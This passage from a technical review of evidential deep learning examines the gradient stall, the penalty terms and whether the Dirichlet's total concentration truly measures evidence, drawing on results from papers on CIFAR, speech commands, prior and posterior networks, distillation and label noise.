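Their remedy is an extra term in the loss. For an exponential output, it is

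−(K/S) × z_c

where training treats the vacuity K/S as a constant. The term adds −K/S to the gradient on the recorded class's logit. With no evidence, this is −1, close to the softmax gradient. As evidence accumulates, the vacuity falls and the term fades. In the last row of the table above, it would change the exponential's gradient from −0.006 to about −1.

Pandey and Yu tested the combinations on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network. The table gives test accuracy:

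| Data term | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5% | 15.7% | 43.0% | 75.7% |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Log marginal likelihood | 61.3% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The extra term greatly improved results with the squared-error loss, but it added only 0.1 to 0.3 points with the two logarithmic losses. In this test, an exponential output and a logarithmic loss were enough to avoid most of the drop in performance.

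A strong penalty made the stall much worse. Pandey and Yu trained networks for 200 epochs with the marginal likelihood and the penalty at full weight, then counted the training images with an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class. The count was all 50,000 images with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus and 48,318 with the exponential. The exponential's count fits poorly with their argument that it has the smallest zero-evidence region. The extra term reduced that count to 30.

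Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, extended the remedy to other output functions by applying the term only while z_c is negative. They also proposed an output function that equals exp(z) for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones. It keeps the exponential's slope where evidence is scarce and grows only linearly where evidence is plentiful. On four image datasets, the extra term improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, whichever output function they used.

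The gains were much larger when labels were scarce. Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained vision transformer to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with five images per class and the penalty at full weight. The extra term raised accuracy from 49.1% to 77.0% with the exponential and from 47.9% to 74.1% with softplus. The ReLU network stayed at 1%, the level of random guessing. The comparison didn't include a softmax network, so it doesn't show whether evidential training is competitive with softmax training when labels are this scarce.

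They also found a case in which a low calibration error hides the failure. On the full CIFAR-100 training set with the penalty at full weight, a network without the extra term had an accuracy of only 34.3% but an ECE of 1.6%, because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy. With the extra term, accuracy was about 70%, but ECE rose to 26.4% because the network was underconfident.

These results suggest using the penalty cautiously when there are many classes. A small weight, like the one *probly* uses on ImageNet, should constrain the evidence much less.

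### The loss at the Dirichlet mean

With an exponential output and the marginal-likelihood loss, the gradient on a class's logit is that class's evidence divided by S. For the recorded class c, e_c/α_c is also subtracted. When the evidence for every class is large, adding 1 to each changes little, so evidence divided by S is close to the mean probability p, and e_c/α_c is close to 1. The gradient is then approximately p − y, as in ordinary cross-entropy training.

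Hayta and colleagues proved a more general result about averaging a loss over the Dirichlet. With two classes, the prediction is one number p with mean m, and a smooth loss near the mean is approximately

L(p) ≈ L(m) + slope × (p − m) + ½ × curvature × (p − m)²

Averaging over the Dirichlet removes the middle term, because p − m averages zero. The average of (p − m)² is the variance, m(1 − m)/(S + 1). This leaves

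average of L(p) ≈ L(m) + ½ × curvature × m(1 − m)/(S + 1)

The same argument works for K classes, where the variances and covariances all contain the factor 1/(S + 1). The Dirichlet-expected loss is therefore the ordinary loss at the mean plus a correction that shrinks as 1/S. For squared error, this decomposition is exact, and the correction is the variance term from the previous section.

This proof requires the curvature to have an upper limit. Cross-entropy has a curvature of 1/p², which grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is why its 1/S rate needs the condition from the previous section, that the mean probability of the recorded class stays above some fixed δ. The gap is then at most (1 + 1/δ)/S. A few values show why the condition matters:

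| α_c | S | Expected cross-entropy | Cross-entropy at the mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.548 | 2.996 | 0.552 |
| 1 | 200 | 5.873 | 5.298 | 0.575 |

In the first two rows, the label keeps half of the total concentration, and increasing that total tenfold reduces the gap to a tenth. In the last two, the label has no evidence, and adding evidence for other classes slightly increases the gap, toward a limit of 0.577. Evidential training therefore reduces to cross-entropy for labels that the network already supports, but not for labels that contradict a confident prediction.

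### Softmax as an evidential classifier

Hayta and colleagues also point out that softmax fits the evidential framework. Setting α_k = exp(z_k), without adding 1, gives a Dirichlet whose mean is the softmax output, so every softmax network already defines a Dirichlet for each input. Cross-entropy at this mean is the usual classification loss.

The width of that Dirichlet may not mean much, though, because cross-entropy alone does not favour one total concentration over another. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a total concentration of 11, and logits of 5, 4 and 3 give 223, but the probabilities and the loss are the same. Any loss that depends only on the Dirichlet's mean also leaves the total concentration undetermined, as long as the output function allows all the concentration parameters to grow in proportion.

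Adding 1 to each class's evidence restores part of the connection between confidence and the amount of evidence. With ten classes, the parameters of the other nine add up to at least 9, so a mean probability of 0.99 for one class requires a total concentration of at least 900. A confident prediction therefore needs a lot of evidence, but a network can also spread the same total evenly over the ten classes and favor none of them.

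If all the evidence supports one class, however, the connection is exact. The mean probability of that class is m = 1 − (K − 1)/S, so

vacuity = K/S = K(1 − m)/(K − 1)

When only one class has evidence, vacuity is a constant multiple of one minus the top class probability, so the two rank predictions in the same order. The penalty pushes networks towards this case by removing evidence for every class except the label. With a strong enough penalty, vacuity should give almost no information beyond the top class probability.

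### The speech-command test

The selective-prediction results in the previous section come from a larger comparison of nine variants of MatchboxNet, a small network for speech commands, on the Google Speech Commands dataset, with five training runs per variant. For variants without the added 1, Hayta and colleagues add the 1 back when calculating vacuity, which doesn't change the ranking.

The last two columns give total accuracy, the share of all test recordings with an accepted and correct prediction, when 99.9% of the accepted predictions are correct. The ranges are two standard deviations across runs:

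| Dirichlet parameters | Loss | Accuracy with nothing withheld | Total accuracy by entropy | Total accuracy by vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(z), i.e. softmax | Cross-entropy | 97.2% | 88.4 ± 2.4% | 62.0 ± 17.1% |
| exp(z) | Cross-entropy and penalty | 96.8% | 84.5 ± 3.1% | 80.4 ± 7.6% |
| exp(z) | Expected cross-entropy | 97.0% | 87.8 ± 6.6% | 50.8 ± 24.5% |
| softplus(z) | Cross-entropy | 97.1% | 87.6 ± 6.4% | 52.9 ± 6.3% |
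| softplus(z) + 1 | Expected cross-entropy and penalty | 96.9% | 81.6 ± 5.8% | 81.6 ± 5.8% |
| softplus(z) + 1 | Expected cross-entropy | 96.7% | 75.6 ± 14.1% | 47.1 ± 15.6% |
| softplus(z) + 1 | Cross-entropy at the mean | 96.8% | 83.6 ± 6.6% | 83.6 ± 6.6% |
| softplus(z) + 1 | Expected squared error and penalty | 96.6% | 80.9 ± 5.1% | 80.9 ± 5.1% |
| softplus(z) + 1 | Squared error at the mean | 96.6% | 82.5 ± 6.1% | 82.5 ± 6.1% |

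The plain softmax network with entropy had the highest average, 6.8 points above that of the evidential network trained with expected cross-entropy and the penalty. The ranges overlap, and the difference is small at less strict targets. When 99% of accepted predictions had to be correct, softmax reached 96.5% and the evidential network 95.8%. At 99.9%, only one accepted prediction in a thousand may be wrong, so a few confident mistakes can change the result a lot.

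Unlike the penalty, averaging the loss over the Dirichlet did not make vacuity more useful. With exp(z) as the parameters, replacing cross-entropy with expected cross-entropy lowered the average from 62.0% to 50.8%, though both figures varied widely between runs. In the evidential network with the penalty, entropy and vacuity gave almost identical results, as expected if nearly all the evidence supports one class. The penalty therefore seems to help vacuity mostly by making it agree with the class probabilities.

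The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the penalty, because only the networks trained without it used weight decay. The penalty also never reached full weight, because training stopped after 200 epochs, well before the end of the phase-in.

Hayta and colleagues list no penalty for the networks trained with losses at the mean, yet vacuity worked as well as entropy for these networks. The network trained with cross-entropy at the mean reached 83.6% by vacuity, while its closest counterpart, trained with expected cross-entropy and no penalty, reached 47.1%. This large difference is surprising if the two losses are nearly the same at high evidence. Either small differences between the losses have a large effect on vacuity, or the networks trained at the mean had an unlisted penalty.

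Hayta and colleagues chose each threshold using the test recordings themselves, so the totals for all nine variants are somewhat optimistic. The test also covers only one dataset and only familiar words, so it doesn't measure how well either score detects unfamiliar inputs.

### Which parts can be dropped?

If the expected loss is close to the loss at the mean, the variance part of the squared-error loss should be unnecessary. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) dropped it in *R-EDL*, made the added constant λ adjustable, and kept the penalty. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the networks detected out-of-distribution images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and from CIFAR-100.

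Their detection score is AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision here is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 83.6% | 79.1 | 84.2 |
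| Without the variance part | 88.5% | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| With λ = 0.1 | 90.0% | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| With both changes (R-EDL) | 90.1% | 85.0 | 87.7 |

Once λ is 0.1, dropping the variance part makes little difference. Dropping it without changing λ appears to help more, but the baseline scores were probably too low. When the same team reran the original method for their follow-up, it reached 88.5% accuracy and AUPRs of 82.3 and 87.1, almost the same as the version without the variance part.

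The effect of λ may be related to the stall. For a loss evaluated at the mean, multiplying all the parameters by λ leaves the loss unchanged but divides its derivatives by λ. At zero evidence, the derivatives are therefore ten times as large with λ = 0.1 as with λ = 1. However, making λ too small can lower accuracy, which was about 90% for values between 0.06 and 0.5 but fell to 83.1% at 0.01.

The follow-up method, Re-EDL, also drops the penalty. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, Chen and colleagues measured an average AUPR of 82.3 for the original method, 83.7 for R-EDL and 85.5 for Re-EDL. Removing the penalty brought no consistent gain when the network had only a few training images per class. They suspect that the penalty limits overfitting when data are scarce. R-EDL was better at detecting images with added noise, scoring 83.0 against 80.2 at a medium noise level.

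In the speech test, vacuity without the penalty was a poor guide to errors, but that task differs from detecting the house numbers in SVHN. On SVHN, the original method scored 82.3 with either vacuity or the top class probability, while Re-EDL scored 89.9 with vacuity and 87.8 with the top probability. Without the penalty, vacuity carries information that the class probabilities lack, which helps to detect house numbers. The speech results suggest that this information can make vacuity worse at finding mistakes on familiar inputs.

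Chen and colleagues tested error detection on CIFAR-10, where Re-EDL scored 98.8 and R-EDL scored 99.0. About 90% of the predictions were correct, so even a random ranking would score around 90, which leaves little room to show a difference. The 99.9% target in the speech test, by contrast, is very sensitive to a few confident mistakes.

### Evidential training and margins

Ordinary cross-entropy training tends towards a maximum-margin boundary on separable data, as Soudry and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing*, found a similar tendency for the expected cross-entropy used in evidential training. They compared its gradient with the solution of a multi-class support vector machine and concluded that training implicitly widens the margin between the recorded class and its competitors.

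Larger gaps between logits in an evidential network don't show that it separates the classes better than a softmax network, because much of the difference comes from the slower growth of softplus. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proves that, if the loss on an example isn't too small, an evidential network needs at least as large a gap as a softmax network to reach the same loss. For example, to give one of ten classes a probability of 0.9 and the rest equal shares, a softmax network needs a gap of 4.4. An evidential network that applies softplus to each logit and adds 1 needs a top logit of about 80.

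Li and colleagues use the margin result to propose a test for uncertainty scores. They argue that a valid score should fall as an example approaches the optimum of the training loss. Vacuity fails this test. Suppose the label is the first of three classes. Parameters of (10, 1, 1) give an expected cross-entropy of 0.19 and a vacuity of 0.25. Adding evidence for the second class, to reach (10, 10, 1), raises the loss to 0.77 but lowers the vacuity to 0.14.

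Li and colleagues propose a score based on the margin between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the other classes, and they report good results in detecting unfamiliar inputs and withholding uncertain predictions. This score is consistent with the training loss, but any score that uses only the margin gives the same value to Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100). It therefore can't distinguish a lack of evidence from strong but evenly divided evidence, a distinction the Dirichlet was meant to provide.

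## What the total evidence measures

People who use evidential networks usually interpret the total concentration S as a measure of how much evidence the network has about an input. *probly*, for example, uses vacuity, K/S, as its score for epistemic uncertainty. The counting interpretation of the Dirichlet makes this claim testable. Updating a flat Dirichlet on n labels for the same input gives S = K + n. If S measures evidence in this sense, it should be small after a few examples, grow as more arrive, and stay small for inputs unlike any in the training set.

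### Prior networks and posterior networks

The dispute over this claim also covers two other ways of training a Dirichlet output. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, train on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For a familiar example, the target is a narrow Dirichlet with a parameter of 1 + ν for the recorded class and 1 for every other class, where ν is typically 100 or 1,000. For an unfamiliar example, the target is the flat Dirichlet. The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted and target distributions. The user therefore has to supply unfamiliar data and decide in advance how much evidence a familiar example should receive.

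Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, don't need unfamiliar data for training. The network reduces each input to a few features, and a separate density model for each class estimates how common those features are in that class. The evidence for a class is this density multiplied by the number of training examples in the class. An input far from the training data should have a low density under every class and so receive little evidence. The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet, which rewards wide distributions.

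### Without a penalty, S grows without limit

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, use a coin to explain the basic problem. Suppose the coin lands on heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and a learner chooses the Beta distribution with the lowest average expected cross-entropy on those tosses. With a mean of 0.7, the loss is 0.664 if S = 10, 0.616 if S = 100 and 0.611 if S = 1,000. For a given mean, a narrower distribution always has a lower loss, so the loss is lowest when the distribution is a single point at 0.7, which corresponds to infinite S.

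The average loss depends only on the proportion of heads, so 7 heads in 10 tosses and 7,000 in 10,000 lead to the same optimum, where the learner is completely certain.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proved a similar result for flexible networks and checked it by training 40 small networks on the same 1,000 examples. With the expected cross-entropy and no penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs, so in practice S depends partly on when training stops.

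### With a penalty, λ fixes S

A penalty on narrow distributions stops this growth. The simplest is λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet to the predicted one, where λ is now the weight of the penalty. Adding it to the expected cross-entropy gives belief matching. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly what such a loss converges to.

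Take one input with label distribution η, and let q be the density of the predicted Dirichlet. The KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet is the average of log q(p) over q, minus a constant. Apart from that constant, the expected loss is therefore the average over q of

−(η_1 log p_1 + … + η_K log p_K) + λ log q(p)

Taking out a factor of λ gives

λ × [log q(p) − log(p_1^(η_1/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ))]

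The product in the second logarithm is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ, apart from its normalising constant. The expected loss is thus λ times the KL divergence between the prediction and that Dirichlet, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two are equal:

α_k = 1 + η_k/λ
S = K + 1/λ

The label distribution determines how the evidence is divided between the classes, but λ alone determines the total. For ten classes and an input whose true class is certain, the optimum is:

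| λ | S | Vacuity | Mean probability of the true class | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

The aleatoric score in the last column is the entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. It should be zero in every row because the true class is certain, but it also changes with λ.

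S would be the same for an input with two equally likely classes, so at the optimum, vacuity can't distinguish clear inputs from ambiguous ones. It can't distinguish common inputs from rare ones either, as long as both occur in the training distribution. Wrong labels replace η with η̃ but leave S unchanged (see the next section).

The formula assumes unlimited data, but S is the same for a finite training set. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) rederives Shen and colleagues' result and adds that a network flexible enough to minimise the loss on every training example gives each recorded class evidence of exactly 1/λ. The vacuity is then the same for all training examples, regardless of the size of the training set.

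In the coin example, N tosses add N to S under Bayes' rule, but minimising the penalised loss adds 1/λ, so the two agree only if λ = 1/N. A fixed λ of 0.01 therefore gives every input the evidence of 100 observations, however many the training data contain. Bengs and colleagues trace this to applying the penalty to each example's loss, which counts the prior once per example instead of once for the whole dataset. They point out that λ could shrink as the dataset grows, but the user would still be setting the uncertainty through the choice of λ.

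### Which methods does the result cover?

The formula holds only if the likelihood is categorical, so that the data term is the expected cross-entropy, and the penalty applies to the whole Dirichlet. Shen and colleagues showed that belief matching, posterior networks and the later version of prior networks all minimise the same function on familiar data, with ν = 1/λ. Posterior networks may be unable to reach the optimum because their density models restrict the evidence they can output. The formula doesn't apply to the first prior networks, which used the KL divergence in the other direction.

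It doesn't give S for Sensoy and colleagues' method either. With squared error as the data term, the same derivation leads to a target density proportional to

exp(−[(p_1 − η_1)² + … + (p_K − η_K)²]/λ)

This target still doesn't depend on the amount of data, but it isn't a Dirichlet, and no simple formula gives the closest Dirichlet to it.

Shen and colleagues' version also penalises all the evidence, whereas the original penalty first removes the evidence for the recorded class. This changes the optimum considerably. With two classes, unlimited data and the original penalty at full weight, the optimum depends on the class probabilities. If the first class is certain, evidence for it is never penalised and the squared error keeps falling as that evidence grows, so S goes to infinity and vacuity to zero. If both classes are equally likely, evidence for either class is penalised half of the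 time. The loss is then lowest with evidence of about 0.12 for each class, which gives a vacuity of 0.89.

Both inputs have unlimited data, so their epistemic uncertainty should be zero. The difference in vacuity comes entirely from label ambiguity, which is aleatoric. This supports Davies and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty lowers the total evidence wherever classes overlap. It also fits the earlier speech-command results, where the penalty made vacuity a much better indicator of mistakes on familiar inputs.

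### Experiments with more data and different penalties

Shen and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts. They trained prior networks, belief matching and posterior networks on datasets of different sizes and measured the mutual information on held-out examples. Mutual information, a common epistemic score, is the entropy of the mean class probabilities minus the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, so it is zero when the Dirichlet shrinks to a point. As the training set grew, accuracy rose, but mutual information stayed almost flat.

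When the researchers varied λ instead, the aleatoric scores changed, even though the data were the same. Both results also appeared on an artificial dataset with three clusters of points.

A further experiment varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the networks detected four kinds of unfamiliar images. Smaller values of λ gave better detection, and λ = 0.0001 gave the best AUROC. At that setting, the target is 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image, which would be far too confident if S were a count, because each class has only 4,000 training images.

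### Can a loss reward honest uncertainty?

Bengs and colleagues (2022) proposed that a loss of this kind should have two properties. The learner's uncertainty should fall, on average, as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the predicted distribution should shrink to a point at the true probabilities. They proved that the expected loss without a penalty lacks the first property, since the learner is certain from the start. They argued that with a penalty, a large λ violates the second property and a very small λ violates the first.

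Shen and colleagues allege an error in the proofs of both results about the penalty. The proofs take the entropy of a single point to be 0, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. The penalty on a single point is therefore infinite, so a point can't be the optimum for any positive λ. According to Shen and colleagues, the claim about small λ no longer holds. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, because the formula S = K + 1/λ shows that the distribution never shrinks to a point for any fixed positive λ.

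The simulation in the 2022 paper is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it seems to have counted the penalty once for the whole dataset instead of on every toss. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution falls from 9.6 bits with 10 tosses to 3.2 bits with 100,000, whereas a penalty on every toss would keep it roughly constant. The results for λ = 10 and 1,000 tosses also match those for λ = 1 and 100 tosses almost exactly. If the penalty was counted once, the simulation shows uncertainty falling with more data, as it should.

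These problems don't affect the paper's more basic argument. Ordinary training can learn class probabilities because labels are samples from them. To learn a distribution over class probabilities in the same way, the network would need samples of class probabilities, but each input has only one true set. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

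Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the argument to other losses. Suppose a learner believes that the class probabilities follow a distribution Q but reports a distribution R. By the learner's own beliefs, the expected loss is

m_1 L(R, 1) + … + m_K L(R, K)

where m_k is the mean probability of class k under Q. Only the mean of Q appears. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it both have a mean of one half, so they expect the same loss from any given report. A report that is best for one of them is also best for the other. No loss that compares a report with a label can therefore make honesty the only best policy for both.

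Their theorem also rules out, under certain conditions, losses for which an honest report ties with others for the lowest expected loss. That seems too strong, because with two classes, squared error at the mean satisfies the conditions, yet every report with the right mean, including the honest one, has the lowest expected loss. But such a loss still doesn't favor the right width, so the conclusion for evidential training is the same.

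Shen and colleagues correctly object that the 2023 result doesn't apply to methods that train on a target distribution instead of labels, so it doesn't rule out the distillation method described below. But the result does apply to standard evidential losses, because they compare a prediction with a label.

### Comparing S with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues proposed a reference distribution as a standard for epistemic uncertainty. It is the distribution of the probabilities that ordinary networks predict for one input when each network is trained on a separately drawn training set of the same size. A faithful evidential network should reproduce this distribution from a single training set.

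They tested this on a two-class problem in which the probability of the first class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the test also covered the empty region from 0.5 to 1. They built the reference distribution from 100 retrained networks and compared it with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, the Beta distributions were far too narrow. With λ = 0.01 they were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Values of λ up to 0.5 did not bring them much closer.

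Their theorem about the penalty is weaker than these results because they prove only that some value of λ gives the wrong distribution for some input. In their proof, λ sets an "uncertainty budget", a fixed total of epistemic uncertainty that the network can divide among the training examples. The size of this budget doesn't come from the data.

Jürgens and colleagues don't regard the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network and the training procedure. Retrained networks can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance if they all learn from annotators with the same bias. Even so, the spread between them normally shrinks as the training sets grow, which S does not do under a fixed λ.

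### S as a score for unfamiliar inputs

S can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues note that detection needs only relative scores, and suggest that S may be a rough estimate of how common an input's features are in the training data.

Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with an older detection method based on energy, which is defined as

−log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

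The energy is low when the logits are high overall, and softmax discards this overall level. The older method trains a classifier to have low energy on familiar inputs and high energy on unfamiliar ones. With Dirichlet parameters in place of the exponentials, the energy is −log S. Training that pushes S towards 1/λ on familiar inputs and towards K on unfamiliar ones does almost the same thing.

If this interpretation is right, the Dirichlet loss itself should matter little. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with the squared difference between log α and log(1 + y/λ), where y is the one-hot label. Detection was about as good as before.

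Unless training includes unfamiliar examples, the loss doesn't determine the total evidence S for unfamiliar inputs. On the artificial clusters, belief matching failed to separate the familiar region from the rest. Prior networks, which were trained on unfamiliar points, and posterior networks, which estimate density, did better. These advantages were not reliable on images. Prior networks were sensitive to the architecture and improved when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalisation. A posterior network with two features mapped unfamiliar images to the same places as familiar ones, so its density model couldn't separate them.

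Some users accept this more limited role for S. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, acknowledges that its loss doesn't lead to the right distribution and defends the output as a useful heuristic. The model uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. This use of S is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that S measures the network's knowledge.

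### A Bayesian reformulation

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the method but changes the claim about what it measures. A full Bayesian treatment has three sources of uncertainty: the outcome varies even when the class probabilities are known, the class probabilities vary for a given network, and the network's parameters are uncertain. Evidential training produces a single network, so it leaves out the third source. Liu and colleagues call only the third source epistemic and argue that vacuity measures the second, known as distributional uncertainty.

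Their main mathematical support is an approximation for large S:

mutual information ≈ (K − 1)/(2S)

When S is large, vacuity is therefore nearly proportional to mutual information. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with increasing image corruption, vacuity rose together with mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet, but the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different pattern.

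The agreement between the first three scores is weak evidence because all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet parameters and shrink roughly as 1/S. It shows that vacuity describes the width of the predicted Dirichlet, but not that the width is right. Liu and colleagues accept the criticism that more data doesn't reduce vacuity to zero, but their version of the method detects unfamiliar images well. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, vacuity gave an AUPR of 92.6, compared with 85.0 for R-EDL, though the result varied by about 6 points between runs.

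### Evidence from the density of nearby examples

Carlotti and colleagues answer the objection by changing how the network gets its evidence. In their method, DIP-EDL, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + n × d(x) × p_k(x)

where n is the number of training examples, d(x) is an estimate of how densely the inputs lie around x, and p_k(x) is an ordinary classifier's probability for class k. For familiar inputs, S now grows with the training set. Where the density is close to zero, the prediction stays close to the flat Dirichlet. Carlotti and colleagues proved that the distribution converges to the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates do.

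DIP-EDL resembles posterior networks but uses one density model for all classes and trains it separately from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it reached an accuracy of 95.0% and detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.966 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.900. On the same two detection tasks, an ensemble of networks scored 0.963 and 0.907, and a posterior network scored 0.776 and 0.769. On a harder task, with galaxy and quasar spectra as familiar data and star spectra as unfamiliar data, DIP-EDL scored 0.679 and the ensemble scored 0.743.

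An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that detection depends on the density estimate. Without it, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.501, no better than chance. Removing the classifier or the factor n left the AUROC at 0.969, the same as the full method's in that test. The detection results therefore confirm that the density estimate works, but they don't show whether S grows at the right rate with more data.

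The formula also depends on the scale of the features. The expected number of training examples near x is n times the density times the volume of the neighbourhood, but DIP-EDL leaves out the volume. Its density model for CIFAR-10 uses 640 features, so doubling the scale of every feature would divide the density by 2^640 without changing the information in the data. Carlotti and colleagues report that their results were robust when they varied a scale parameter, but that parameter is another setting that affects S. DIP-EDL does make S depend on the amount of data, but it drops the evidential loss to do so.

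### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues' solution keeps a Dirichlet output but gives it a meaningful target. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each. For each input, a single evidential network learns to output a Dirichlet that gives high density to the 100 classifiers' predictions. The network trains on class probabilities instead of labels, which supplies the information that Bengs and colleagues found missing.

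The epistemic score of this network fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike those of the other methods. Its detection of unfamiliar images was also good. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score:

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
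| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Distillation from 100 networks | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Belief matching did almost as well, even though its target for S does not depend on the amount of data. Good detection is therefore poor evidence that a score measures knowledge. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage for distillation on CIFAR-100.

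Distillation answers the main objection, but the width of its Dirichlet still depends on how the subsets are drawn. Any two subsets share most of their examples, so their networks differ less than networks trained on independent datasets would. A simple average computed on 80% subsets has only half the standard deviation it would have across independent full-size samples, though the networks' random starting weights add some variation. Distillation also loses part of the appeal of evidential training because it requires training 100 other networks first, although a prediction still takes one pass through one network.

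## Evidential losses trained on wrong labels

Label noise changes the class probabilities a network learns. In an evidential network, it could also change the total concentration S, which many users read as the amount of evidence. Whether S responds to noise depends on the penalty in the loss.

### The optimum under symmetric noise

For belief matching with penalty weight λ, the population optimum on clean labels is α_k = 1 + η_k/λ. With noisy labels, η̃ takes the place of η:

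α_k = 1 + η̃_k/λ

For the ten-class example with λ = 0.01, this gives:

| | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter of the true class | 101 | 61 |
| Parameter of each other class | 1 | 5.4 |
| Total concentration S | 110 | 110 |
| Vacuity | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric score | 0.43 | 1.63 |
| Mutual information | 0.035 | 0.040 |

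These figures are calculated from the theorem, not measured. They assume unlimited data, a fully flexible network and this particular loss.

The noise moves 40 units of evidence from the true class to the other nine, so the mean probability of the true class falls and the aleatoric score rises. The total evidence is unchanged, so vacuity stays the same, and mutual information barely changes. This is reasonable if label noise counts as aleatoric uncertainty, but vacuity alone would not reveal that 40% of the labels are wrong.

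The full Dirichlet doesn't reveal the cause either, because clean labels with a true label distribution of (0.6, 0.044, …) give the same optimum.

Vacuity also cannot be used to detect memorisation. A network that fits every training label gives a mislabelled image a parameter of 101 for the wrong class and a vacuity of 0.09, the same vacuity as for a correctly labelled image.

### Dissonance, a score for conflicting evidence

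Subjective logic has a separate score, dissonance, for evidence that supports competing classes. Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, calculate it from the beliefs b_k = e_k/S. For each pair of classes, they first measure how evenly the belief is balanced:

Bal(i, j) = 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j)

The balance between the beliefs b_i and b_j in two classes is 1 if they are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. Each class i has an average balance with the other classes, where class j has weight b_j. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by b_i.

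With parameters of (20, 20, 20), vacuity is 0.05 and dissonance is 0.95. With (20, 20, 50), dissonance falls to 0.59 because one class has more evidence than the others. With (6, 1, 1), only one class has any evidence, so dissonance is zero, although vacuity is 0.375.

In the ten-class example, dissonance rises from 0 with clean labels to 0.24 with 40% noise, so it does reflect the conflict. But it also depends heavily on how the wrong labels are distributed. If they all went to one class instead of nine, the evidence would be 60 against 40 and dissonance would be 0.73. Dissonance can therefore be low despite a high error rate when the errors are spread over many classes.

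When only two classes have evidence, dissonance is twice the smaller belief. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), which maps dissonance and vacuity onto regions of an image, gives an example where the evidence is split between cat and dog, with a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. By the formula above, the two beliefs would be about 0.35 and 0.37. The formula also limits dissonance to at most one minus the vacuity, but a brain scan in the same study has a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37, so the study may define its scores somewhat differently.

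Low vacuity with high dissonance suggests that the network has seen similar inputs with conflicting labels. *EVINET* (2025), a classifier for graph nodes, uses dissonance this way to flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. Dissonance still can't show whether the conflict comes from bad labels or ambiguous inputs, since it is calculated from the same parameters.

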